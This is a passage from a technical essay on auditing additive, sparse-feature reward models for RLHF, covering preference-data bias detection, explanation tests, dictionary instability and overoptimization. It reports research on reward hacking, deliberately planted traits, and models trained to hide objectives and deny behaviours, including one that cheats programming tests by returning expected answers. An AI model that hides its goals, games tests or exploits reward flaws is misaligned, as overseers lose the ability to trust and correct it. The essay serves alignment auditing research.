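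### Looking for unwanted lessons in the data

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) try to find such biases before training starts. They study DPO, which needs no separate reward model, so they inspect the preference data instead. Their main dataset is Ai2's Dolci, which has about 260,000 pairs.

They begin by grouping sparse-autoencoder features that tend to activate together, which gives 814 groups. They then sort the preference pairs into 512 topics according to which feature groups are active in either answer. This step ignores which answer the label favors, because otherwise the topics would already contain the pattern that the test is meant to find. For each topic and feature group, they compute

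Δ = average(preferred − rejected) inside the topic − average(preferred − rejected) outside it.

Here "preferred" and "rejected" stand for how widely the group's features are active in each answer. Subtracting the outside average removes general tendencies. For example, if preferred answers are usually longer, most features will be active in them more often. The researchers keep a result only if it has the same sign in both halves of the data.

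A second test starts from the prompt and can show whether the data reward refusals only for dangerous requests or also for harmless ones. A sum of separate terms cannot represent that distinction.

To check the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci and measured how its answers changed. The topic test predicted the changes accurately (R² = 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit), and the prompt test was less accurate (R² = 0.58). The topic test had also found pairs that reward complying with unsafe requests, and the trained model did become less safe.

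Once developers have found an unwanted concept, they can try to keep the model from learning it in four ways.

- Steering adds the concept's direction to the activations during training. The model then already expresses the concept, so training has less reason to strengthen it.
- Reward correction replaces the reward r with r − λs, where s is the concept's strength and λ sets the size of the correction. Because the optimal policy grows exponentially with the reward, this divides out a factor for the concept.
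- Prompting adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behavior during training. Developers leave the instruction out afterwards, and ideally the behavior disappears with it.
- Data filtering removes the pairs or individual words that express the concept.

Bhalla and colleagues first tested these methods on traits they had planted, including exaggerated cheerfulness, overconfidence and a habit of working goblins into explanations. To plant a trait, they rewrote answers for 5% of the prompts used in instruction training and, for another 5% of prompts, in the preference data, created pairs in which only the preferred answer had the trait. After this training, the model brought up goblins in 50% of its answers on a standard set of test prompts. All four methods substantially reduced the planted traits, although removing individual words worked less well for traits such as overconfidence,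 which aren't tied to particular words.

Dolci's own faults were harder to remove. The prompt test had pointed to four behaviors: flattering users who speculate about physics, writing questionable fan fiction, recognizing which benchmark a question comes from, and inventing links in answers on sensitive topics. Ordinary DPO strengthened all four. The best method reduced each one on average, but only the drop in invented links was statistically significant. Many of the prompt groups each make up only 0.1% of the data, or about 260 pairs, and related examples elsewhere can teach the same behavior. For instance, removing the fan-fiction pairs didn't fully stop the model from learning to write such stories.

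The methods did better on refusals, which many more pairs affect. Across four language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, only reward correction fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. Prompting gave no consistent improvement.

Related concepts are also hard to separate. When the researchers tried to reduce one kind of formatting, such as bold type, the model usually used fewer tables and emojis as well. Detecting formatting with sparse features caused fewer of these side effects than other detection methods did, but it also reduced the targeted formatting less.

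### Testing explanations by changing the answer

Rudin's objection that an explanation of a black box can be wrong applies to all this work. ProPublica could only fit its own model to COMPAS scores, but developers who have the reward model can test an explanation by changing the property cited in it, keeping the rest of the answer the same, and checking whether the score changes.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) turns this check into a training method. A language model, the explainer, reads two answers that a reward model has scored and describes properties that might explain why one scored higher. Another language model adds each property to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passes if adding the property raises the score and removing it lowers the score. DPO then trains the explainer to prefer explanations that pass.

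In one published example, the task is to solve 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, and the correct answer is v = −1. The reward model RM-Mistral-7B preferred an answer that worked through several steps to reach v = 24 over one that simply gave v = 4. The explainer attributed this preference to the step-by-step working. Adding steps to the short answer raised its score by 1.3 points, and removing them from the long answer lowered its score by 3.6. The explanation passes this test, and it reveals that the model rewards visible working even when the result is wrong.

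The table shows the percentage of explanations that passed both tests on 300 new pairs. The ranges cover three language models used as the explainer.

| Reward model | Properties from a fixed list | GPT-4o | Explainer trained on test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 21.1 | 35.6 | 44.4–48.4 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 23.1 | 35.0 | 38.0–41.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19.2 | 38.1 | 42.9–45.3 |

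If the edits moved scores up or down at random, 25% of explanations would pass. The trained explainer clearly does better than both chance and GPT-4o, but more than half of its explanations still fail. These results support Rudin's warning, because failed explanations can sound plausible, but also the reply to her, because the test identifies which ones failed.

Passing this kind of test is fairly weak evidence, because any change in the right direction counts, however small, and an edit can change more than the named property. In one example, adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of an answer raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03. The edit was meant to show that the reward model scores direct answers higher, but the new sentence also cleared up a contradiction in the original.

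He and colleagues also used explanations that passed to repair reward models. They looked for cases in which the reward model disagreed with people, and found that RM-Mistral-7B favored properties such as padding, polished wording and precise-sounding statements of uncertainty. They had GPT-4o add these properties to rejected answers, then trained the reward model further on a mix of the new pairs and ordinary ones. Accuracy on RewardHackBench, which tests resistance to such tricks, rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same number of ordinary pairs raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain came from the extra training. The targeted pairs mattered more on a second test of bias, where they raised accuracy from 69.0% to 74.5%, compared with 70.1% for ordinary pairs. General accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 63.5% to 62.2% with the targeted pairs.

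Tests like these can show that a particular explanation is wrong, but not that a list of explanations is complete. An additive reward model gives a complete list of contributions to its score, though developers would need to test its feature labels in much the same way.

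## Whether people can audit an additive reward

A complete list of contributions helps developers only if they can draw correct conclusions from it. Suppose they want to know whether an additive reward model rewards flattery. They would look for features labeled as flattery and, if the weights were positive, conclude that flattering answers score higher. That conclusion could be wrong if the labels are inaccurate, if the weight for flattery is on another feature, or if adding flattery also changes other features. Even if the list is accurate, developers still have to notice the problem among thousands of entries.

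### How a dictionary divides up concepts

A sparse autoencoder does not necessarily divide text into the concepts a person would choose. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives an example in which a small dictionary has one feature for base64, a way of writing computer files as plain text, while a larger one has separate features for the digits and letters in it. Researchers call this feature splitting.

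*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask et al., 2025) compared dictionaries of different sizes and counted a feature in the larger dictionary as new if its direction was unlike every direction in the smaller one. When the dictionary size was doubled, only a third of the larger dictionary's features represented new concepts, according to a summary in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). The rest were variants of concepts that the smaller dictionary already covered.

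Splitting a feature into narrower ones makes the weights harder to estimate. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) explains that the narrower features rarely overlap, because a text that activated several of them would need a less sparse representation. If flattery splits into ten features, the fit has to estimate each weight from about a tenth of the flattering answers, so the typical error in each weight is about three times as large. Developers who want to stop rewarding flattery also have to find all ten features. They can't use accuracy to choose a dictionary, since SARM's benchmark score hardly changed when Zhang and colleagues quadrupled the number of features.

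Absorption is harder to spot. It can leave the feature "refuses" at zero when "refuses a harmful request" is active. This happens because the autoencoder can use one fewer active feature by adding the general feature's direction to the specialized one and leaving the general one off. *A is for Absorption* (2024) reproduced absorption in artificial data and proved that it lowers the autoencoder's training loss when one concept occurs only alongside a broader one.

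An additive head can compensate for absorption in its scores, but its weights become misleading. Suppose a reward model should subtract 0.4 for medical advice and another 0.3 if the advice includes a drug dose. If the dose feature absorbs the advice feature, its weight becomes −0.7 and every score stays the same. If a developer then tries to remove the penalty for medical advice by setting the advice feature's weight to zero, the change works for advice without a dose, but advice with a dose still loses 0.7 points instead of 0.3.

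*SAEBench* (2025) measures absorption using the first letters of words, where the right answer is known. It gives the example of a feature for words starting with S that activates on 95% of them and fails on an arbitrary 5%. Nobody has a comparable set of known answers for flattery. The usual labeling method can also miss these failures, because it relies on the texts that activate a feature most strongly. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that these texts can all fit the label even if the feature doesn't activate on other texts that contain the concept. Testing labels on new pairs, as Movva and colleagues did for WIMHF, catches some of these failures.

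A smaller dictionary, such as a list of 32 features, is easy to read, but each feature is more likely to be a mixture of concepts. The same review describes this problem as hedging, in which having too few features makes the dictionary merge concepts that often occur together.

### Dictionaries that change with the random seed

An autoencoder starts training from random values set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of dictionaries that differed only in the seed, in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They counted a feature as shared if it had a close counterpart in the other dictionary, comparing both the encoder and the decoder. In dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. Many of the unshared features still had good labels, so a single dictionary probably misses some understandable features.

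Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement in a smaller model. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on GPT-2 and checked how often each feature reappeared in other runs. The table compares several types of autoencoder. A feature is stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. Reconstruction is the share of the variation in the activations that the dictionary reproduces.

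| Autoencoder | Active features | Reconstruction | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| Older version with a penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |

SARM uses the TopK rule with 144 or 192 active features, and the table suggests that more active features make a dictionary less stable. Paulo and Belrose also found that larger dictionaries overlap less. Retraining a SARM with a new seed could therefore produce a noticeably different list of features, even if its scores hardly changed.

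Gerasimov and colleagues argue that unstable features matter little. Removing stable features harmed reconstruction and next-word prediction much more than removing unstable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features from different runs also cover roughly the same part of the activation space, though each run divides it differently. The researchers built more stable dictionaries by pooling features from several runs and keeping those that recurred, and these dictionaries reconstructed activations almost as well.

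This reply works for most uses of a dictionary, but less well for auditing a reward. The unstable features respond mainly to surface details such as word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. Labels for 38.9% of them mention substrings, compared with 11.3% for stable features. Reward models can be sensitive to such details, and often give higher scores to bold text, so a feature that barely affects the next word might still affect the score.

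### Good reasoning or just a finished answer

Even a stable feature that separates good answers from bad ones may respond to something other than quality. In August 2026, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues tried to find features that represent good reasoning, in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*. They collected answers that language models had written during GRPO training, each with a reward between −1 and 3. They labeled 1,000 answers with a reward of at least 2 "good" and 1,000 with a reward of at most 0.5 "bad". They trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for these answers, and used the rewards only to choose the texts.

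The silhouette score measures how well the features separated the two groups. It is near 0 when groups overlap and 1 when they are completely distinct. With all features, the score was 0.005. Keeping only the features that individually distinguished the groups and projecting them onto a map raised it to 0.79. The higher score does not by itself show that these features detect good reasoning.

The researchers then checked how well much simpler information could separate the same answers.

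| Information available to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Words and short phrases | 0.84 |
| The same, without digits or words tied to the answer format | 0.83 |
| Length, a completed reasoning section and a boxed final answer | 0.70 |
| Length only | 0.60 |

Good answers had a median length of 1,211 words, compared with 453 for bad ones. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the good answers and 69% of the bad ones. All the good answers completed their reasoning section, compared with 83% of the bad ones. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly reflect whether the model finished its solution.

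That conclusion is plausible but goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The AUC of 0.70 has a standard deviation of 0.20 across test splits, and the word-based classifier did nearly as well without the obvious signs of a finished answer. The controls clearly show that wording separates the groups, but they show less clearly how much of that separation is due to completeness.

The researchers also tried a published autoencoder trained on ordinary text. None of its features passed their selection threshold, and its 50 most promising features gave a silhouette score of only 0.02. The score of 0.79 therefore came partly from training the autoencoder and choosing its features on the same 2,000 answers used for the test. Each result comes from a single run, and the study didn't include an autoencoder trained on similar answers that hadn't been filtered by reward.

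The study did not include a reward model, but an additive one could have the same problem. If GPT-4o labeled such a feature from its top texts, the label might well be "careful mathematical reasoning", and a positive weight would then look reassuring. Developers could check the label by comparing the feature's activation on answers of equal length that all end in a boxed result, half with sound reasoning and half with faulty reasoning.

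### Correlated features can trade weight

Suppose every label is accurate. The weights can still be misleading, because features that occur together can share credit in many ways. If two features always have the same strength z, their combined contribution is

w₁z + w₂z = (w₁ + w₂)z.

The scores depend only on the sum of the weights, so the weight pairs (0.8, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (2.0, −1.2) give identical predictions. But a reader would draw a different conclusion from each pair about what the model rewards.

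Features don't have to be identical for this to happen. Let z₁ and z₂ be the differences in two features' strengths between the answers in a pair, each scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, with correlation ρ. Moving an amount δ of weight from one feature to the other changes the gap between the answers' scores by δ(z₂ − z₁), which has a standard deviation of

δ · √(2(1 − ρ)).

If "flatters the user" and "opens warmly" have a correlation of 0.95, and a weight of 0.5 moves entirely from the first to the second, the reward typically changes by 0.16 points. That shifts the predicted preference by at most about 4 percentage points, and these shifts often cancel out over many pairs. The two models could be indistinguishable on a benchmark. Correlated features are common in these dictionaries. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* describes families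 of features that tend to activate together.

If several simple models are about equally accurate, the one that developers happen to fit isn't the only reasonable description of people's preferences. This is a drawback of the Rashomon effect, the existence of many good models, which Rudin uses to argue that one of them is probably simple.

Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, fitted several kinds of GAM to ten datasets and found that models with nearly equal accuracy can have different curves. Averaged over the datasets, the AUCs of the four best methods differed by at most 0.002. On reoffending data from Broward County, Florida, used in the debate over COMPAS, those methods and a variant of the EBM all had AUCs between 0.742 and 0.745. Yet a spline model showed a strong effect of race, while the EBM variant showed almost none. The spline model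 also showed risk rising steeply with length of stay, whereas another method gave a flat line.

The standard EBM updates each feature in turn, so correlated features share the credit. The variant always updates whichever feature reduces the error most, so a strong feature can take all the credit and leave none for race. The variant's curve for race is flat, but its predictions can still be related to race because correlated features can carry the same information. Rudin criticized ProPublica for inferring from one model that another depended on race. A reader who can see all of the variant's curves could make the opposite mistake, inferring from the flat one that the predictions are unrelated to race.

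The variant also did worse for some small groups. Its overall loss on the Florida data was 0.5% higher than the standard EBM's, but its loss for the 31 Asian defendants was 6.5% higher, an estimate that is very uncertain because the group is so small. On census data, its loss was 5.3% higher overall and 19% higher for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "other".

The choice of method determines which data errors a reader can see. In a dataset of intensive-care patients, missing values for one measure of lung function had been replaced by the average, 332. Doctors usually skip this test for healthier patients, so the patients assigned this value had a low risk. The EBM's curve drops sharply at 332, revealing the error, while the spline smooths over the drop and distorts the curve around it.

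Chang and colleagues recommend models that spread effects over many features, because these are less likely to hide a bias. Training a reward head by gradient descent tends to spread effects this way, since each step adjusts every feature that differs between the two answers. But it also leaves auditors with a longer list of smaller weights to read. Reporting the total contribution of each group of correlated features would help, because the total changes much less than its parts. Developers could also refit the head on many resamples of the data, as Caruana and colleagues did for pneumonia. Weights that shift between correlated features from one resample to the next would have wide error bars.

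### Contributions and causes

A contribution is part of an arithmetic breakdown of the score, but an auditor usually wants to know what would happen if something changed. Nadaf compared contributions with the effects of such changes in opaque reward models from Skywork and in ArmoRM. Each model has 32 layers, and each layer has an attention block and a small neural network called an MLP. The outputs of these 64 components are added together, so the reward head's score can be split into 64 contributions plus a term for the input. This split is called linear attribution.

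Nadaf measured each component's causal effect by replacing its activations for the preferred answer with its activations for the rejected answer, rerunning the rest of the model and recording the change in the score. The table gives the rank correlation between the sizes of the contributions and the sizes of these changes. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

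| Preference pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| **Mean** | **−0.256** | **−0.027** |

Attribution didn't predict the effect of intervening. In the Skywork helpfulness pair, the components with the largest contributions were in the last layers, but intervening on components in the first layers had the largest effects. Nadaf's explanation is that later components are redundant, so others compensate when one is changed, whereas the whole model depends on the early ones.

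Each correlation comes from a single preference pair, and two details suggest that the swaps didn't work fully as intended. Replacing the first MLP changed the score by 30 points, although two answers in a helpfulness pair usually differ by only about 6, so the swap probably scrambled the model's input instead of substituting one answer's content for the other's. The last MLP contributed 5.6 points by attribution, but swapping it had almost no effect. Either its contribution was nearly the same for both answers, or the swap missed the token that the reward head reads. Redundancy can't explain the result, because only a final rescaling and the reward head come after that MLP. Nadaf's general warning is sound, but these numbers are weak evidence of how large the gap is.

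With an additive head, developers can calculate a feature's effect in the last step without running an experiment. Setting the feature's strength to zero at the head changes the score by exactly −wᵢzᵢ. By comparison, swapping all 64 components for one pair took Nadaf about half an hour on a high-end GPU.

Editing the text is different. The encoder and the layers below it recompute every feature, so the change in the score is

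Δr = Σ wⱼ · (zⱼ after the edit − zⱼ before the edit).

Suppose an answer includes a link to a source, and "cites a source" contributes 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.0 point. Deleting the link removes that point, but it also turns off "contains a web address", which contributed −0.9. Under the TopK rule, this makes room for a feature that was previously too weak, "gets to the point", which adds 0.2. The score rises by 0.1, even though the citation was listed as contributing a full point.

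A developer can trust an additive breakdown to show how the head computed a particular score, but not to predict how the score would change for a different answer. To test that, developers have to edit the answer and score it again, as in *RewardExplainer*. The test is more informative with an additive model because developers can see which other features changed along with the one they meant to change.

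### Whether people notice mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether seeing a model's weights helps people catch its errors. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Some saw the model's weights and others saw only its prediction. The model used either two features or eight, but both versions predicted the same price for nearly every apartment, so differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

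The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, even when an apartment had more bathrooms than bedrooms, so it predicted far too high a price for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature model's weights were better at guessing what it would predict. But people who saw weights corrected the inflated price less than people who didn't. The second experiment, with prices closer to the US average, gave the same result.

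In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before seeing the model, and the disadvantage disappeared. It returned in the fourth, except among people who saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers suspect that the weights had distracted people from the apartment. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights were also the worst at predicting the model's output and at estimating ordinary prices. SARM-4B adds up 192 features for each answer, far more than the eight weights these participants saw.

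These participants were members of the public who judged one case at a time. An auditor of a reward model instead looks through the model before anyone uses it and predicts where it will fail. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did this when they designed the experiment. They could see that the model put an unreasonable value on extra bathrooms, so they knew which apartments it would misprice, and they say this would have been harder with a black box. This is a good argument for readable weights, although the researchers had built the model themselves and had at most eight labels to read, all accurate.

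### Audits by teams and by AI agents

In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic ran an experiment closer to a real audit. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models and to hide this objective, then asked teams who didn't know the objective to find it. Three of the four teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Four teams are too few to show how much any particular tool helped, and a team can't repeat the test once it has learned the answer.

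AI agents let researchers repeat an audit as often as they like. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced agents that carry out such investigations on their own, including the same search for a hidden objective. Sheshadri and colleagues then built a larger test with 56 language models. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or inventing citations, and has been trained to deny it. An agent questions a model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then makes ten guesses about the behavior. A run succeeds if any guess is right, and the researchers ran each combination of model and tool 16 times.

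The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, in which another language model wrote varied openings for the target to continue as plain text. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, though they helped with one behavior, a bias against AI regulation. In one version of the model, the agent found this bias in 8 of 16 runs with autoencoder features and in 1 of 16 without, but it found the bias in 14 or 15 runs with each of three other tools.

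The agent sometimes had the right evidence and failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned only the answers the tests expected. The autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding.

An additive reward model should be easier to audit than these language models, because each feature's weight shows its direct effect on the score. In *AuditBench*, the agent saw only which features were active on 50 general prompts and had to guess how they related to behavior. The agent also ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones have far surpassed. Still, the failure on programming problems could recur, since an auditor who sees a positive weight on a feature about test formats can't tell from that alone that the reward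 model favors cheating.

### Checking thousands of terms automatically

Defenders of additive reward models can reply that no person needs to read the whole list, because language models already write the labels and can also check them. Paulo and Belrose automatically labeled and scored every feature in two dictionaries of about 32,000 features each. For each feature, a language model read the label and judged which of 200 texts activated the feature, when half of them did. Doing the same for SARM-4B's 65,536 features would take about 13 million judgments, which is impractical for people but feasible for a language model.

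The labels scored 0.72 on average, where guessing would score about 0.5, and only a quarter scored above 0.8. A good score can also be misleading if the feature is rare. Suppose a label lets a language model recognize 80% of the texts that activate a feature and 90% of those that don't, for a score of 0.85. If the feature is active in 1% of texts, then among 10,000 texts the model would correctly pick out 80 and wrongly pick out 990. Only about 7% of the texts it picked would activate the feature.

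Automated label scores also need a control. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. Some labels for the resulting features still scored well. Retraining with a new seed exposed the problem, because few of the features reappeared. An automated audit could test each label on new texts, retrain the dictionary with another seed, and edit answers to see whether the reward changes as the feature's weight suggests.

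How much of this work is necessary depends on how many features matter. If a hundred features accounted for nearly all the differences between answers' scores, a small team could check them by hand. Nadaf proposes measuring this for opaque reward models that researchers have split into dictionary features, but hasn't done so yet. SARM's published weights are tiny, which suggests that its scores depend on far more than a hundred features.

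## What happens when a model is trained against an additive reward

A benchmark tests a reward model on existing answers, but during training the policy keeps writing new ones, and the algorithm reinforces those that score highest. Suppose a reward model overrates one unusual kind of answer that makes up 0.1% of a benchmark. The mistake hardly affects benchmark accuracy, but training can make that kind of answer common. So high accuracy on fixed pairs is not enough to show that a reward model is safe to train with.

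### How a rising score can lower quality

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect. Asking people to judge every new answer would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for them. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimized language models against those. The scores from both the large and small reward models rose at first, but later the large model's score fell while the small model's kept rising, which researchers call overoptimization.

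They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of the KL divergence. When they sampled n answers and kept the one with the highest score, the large model's score followed

quality = d(a − b·d).

The constant a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how quickly that rate of improvement falls. Quality peaks at d = a/(2b). Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d. Larger reward models and more preference data raised quality. A penalty on the KL divergence didn't improve quality at a given distance from the starting point, so its effect resembled stopping training early.

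Independent, normally distributed noise added to true quality can't explain the fall. With such noise in the score, choosing high-scoring answers still improves quality, only more slowly. When quality and noise have equal variance, each extra point of score brings half a point of quality on average. Quality can fall only if the errors are of another kind, such as errors that grow as answers become more unusual.

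A single weight in an additive reward model can cause such an error. Suppose people like answers to cite sources, but only up to a point. If the strength of "cites a source" rises by m, quality changes by m − 0.1m², which peaks at m = 5 and returns to zero at m = 10. The reward model gives this feature a single weight of 0.5, so its score rises by 0.5m. If strengths are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the best policy under the usual KL penalty, with coefficient β, raises the average strength by 0.5/β. With β = 0.1 the increase is 5, which is ideal. With β = 0.05 it is 10, so the score rises by 5 points but quality is no better than before training. Since m is proportional to d (the square root of the KL divergence) in this example, quality follows the same curve that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found when choosing the best of n answers.

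A generalized additive model could avoid the problem, because its curve can level off where people stop preferring more citations. But it can learn this only if some preference pairs contain answers with that many citations.

### What accuracy predicts about the trained policy

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. Two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. But a policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the performance of one trained with RRM-32B collapsed even as its rewards rose.

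RRM-32B chose the right answer for a bad reason more often than Qwen3-14B did. In the paper's example of this fault, someone's presentation has gone badly, and a judge correctly prefers the comforting reply, but only because it uses bullet points. On one benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro rated the reasons unsound in 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

Across all the judges, accuracy correlated with the trained policy's performance at only 0.22 to 0.38, while the share of pairs judged correctly and for sound reasons correlated with it at 0.92 to 0.96. The study covers only a few judges, and their accuracies were so similar that a strong correlation with accuracy was unlikely.

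This finding favors readable reward models because developers could check before training whether a model rewards comfort or bullet points. The feature contributions in an additive model determine its score, even if their labels are misleading, whereas a judge's written explanation may not reflect how it made its choice.

A more accurate reward model sometimes trains a worse policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) compared judges that reason before choosing between two stories with judges that choose immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but the immediate ones trained better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. Training raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge from 60.0% to 83.2%. A policy trained against this judge reached a rating of 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 of a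 policy trained against the untrained judge.

A larger model supplied these ratings. Like the judges that did best, it chooses immediately, so it may share their preferences. A limited check with a different rater was inconclusive.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training is slow when a reward model gives nearly the same score to all of a policy's answers, even if it ranks them correctly. For example, in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a reward based on an 8-billion-parameter model was accurate on fixed data, but its scores hardly differed within eight sampled groups of four answers. A 1.7-billion-parameter version spread its scores more widely and trained the best policy. In an additive model, this spread comes only from features that differ between answers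 to the same prompt, so developers can measure in advance which features produce it.

Malik and colleagues found that policies performed significantly worse when the reward model came from a different starting model than the policy, even if the reward model scored near the top of their benchmark. SARM's benchmark score is therefore a weak guide to how well it would train a particular policy.

The amount of preference data may also limit how far optimization can usefully go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on the improvement:

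gain in quality ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

Here σ is the spread in quality among answers, K is the KL divergence allowed between the policy and the starting model, M is the number of preference pairs, and p is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting model can't raise the limit. More data raises the limit slowly. Even if p is 1, increasing M from 1,000 to 80,000 raises it by about 26%. In experiments with up to 300,000 pairs, a law of this form explained 97 to 99% of the variation in results.

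The proof assumes that comparing two answers reveals nothing about any other answer. In an additive reward model, a comparison does affect how other answers are scored, because the model applies each weight to every answer that has the feature. The model could therefore exceed the proof's limit if it has the right features, but a wrong weight causes the same error in every answer with that feature.

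### How each feature changes the policy's odds

As described earlier, the best policy under the KL penalty reweights each answer by e^(r/β). When r is a sum, this factor becomes a product:

e^(r/β) = e^(w₁z₁/β) × e^(w₂z₂/β) × …

Each feature therefore multiplies the odds separately. The table shows the effect on a feature that appears at strength 1 in 1% of the starting model's answers, assuming the answers otherwise score the same.

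| Weight | Factor when β is 0.1 | Share of answers under the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.6 | 1.6% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.3 | 20 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 148 | 60% |
| 1.0 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

A misplaced weight of 0.3 on a feature would be easy to miss on a benchmark, because it moves the predicted preference between two otherwise equal answers only from 50% to 57%. But training against that reward makes the feature 17 times as common.

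An auditor can do this calculation before training starts, but needs each feature's strength as well as its weight. The two matter equally, and SARM's published weights are below 0.001. Developers would need to sample answers from the starting model, record each feature's strength and list the features with the largest factors. With an opaque reward model, they could calculate the factor for each whole answer but couldn't divide it exactly among readable features.

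The calculation describes an ideal result. Real algorithms may stop well short of it, and they can reinforce only outputs the policy happens to produce. The policy may also reach feature strengths that never occurred in the sample, and a term with a fixed weight has no upper limit.

Bhalla and colleagues use the same decomposition for rewards in general, but have to assume that the rewarded concepts are independent. For an additive reward model, the product is exact without this assumption. Their method of subtracting λ times a concept's strength from the reward is then the same as lowering one feature's weight by λ.

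Weight can shift between correlated features without affecting a reward model's accuracy. For example, flattery and warm openings might have weights of 2.0 and −1.2 in one model and 0.8 and 0 in another. A policy that learns to flatter without a warm opening receives 2.0 points per unit of flattery from the first model but only 0.8 from the second. Two reward models with identical accuracy can therefore train very different policies. Adding up the weights of correlated features gives a stable description of the preference data but hides this difference.

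### Evidence that sparse rewards resist exploitation

A feature with zero weight leaves the odds unchanged, so a reward with few nonzero weights should give a policy fewer flaws to exploit. There is some support for simpler rewards, since SparseRM does slightly better on a policy's own answers and compositional preference models remain stable across many candidate answers.

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, design a reward model around this idea. Its score is

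r(x, y) = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + …, with 1,024 terms.

θ measures how strongly an answer shows each factor, and Φ contains weights that all answers share. Neither can be negative. The model learns a probability distribution for each value instead of a single number, and training penalizes distributions that stray from a prior favoring small values. Factors and weights therefore tend to stay near zero unless the preference data justify larger ones. The method doesn't use an autoencoder. A small network learns the factors along with the rest of the reward model, and GPT-5 describes some of them afterwards.

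Trained on 40,000 preference pairs with Gemma-2B as the base, this additive model predicted 74.2% of held-out choices, compared with 68.8% for an ordinary reward model with the same base and data. However, the additive model's factors could take on any meaning that improved the predictions, and its head has an extra layer.

The evidence on exploitable biases is mixed. Duan and colleagues tested pairs in which the worse answer is longer and better formatted. The correlation between length and score was 0.488 for the ordinary model and 0.123 for their model. But accuracy on these pairs rose only from about 34% to 36%, still worse than guessing. When the better answer also had the better formatting, accuracy rose from 76% to 83%. The accuracy gap between the two kinds of pair widened, so their model seems to depend on style at least as much as the ordinary one.

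An 8-billion-parameter version of the reward model was also used to train policies. GPT-4.1 rated the trained Llama-3.1-8B above the original in 50% of comparisons, below it in 22% and tied with it in the rest. Two human experts who judged 50 pairs preferred the trained model 51% of the time and the original 31%. Both comparisons were with the original model, so they show that the training helped, but not whether it helped more than an ordinary reward model would have.

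On eight standard benchmarks, the paper reports average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 points for two policies, but its averages for the starting models don't match the scores it lists. Recalculating the averages from those scores gives gains of 7.5 and 0.2 points. Most of the 7.5-point gain comes from one trivia test and one reading test, and the average gain on the other six is 0.6 points. For the second policy, four of the five competing methods did better.

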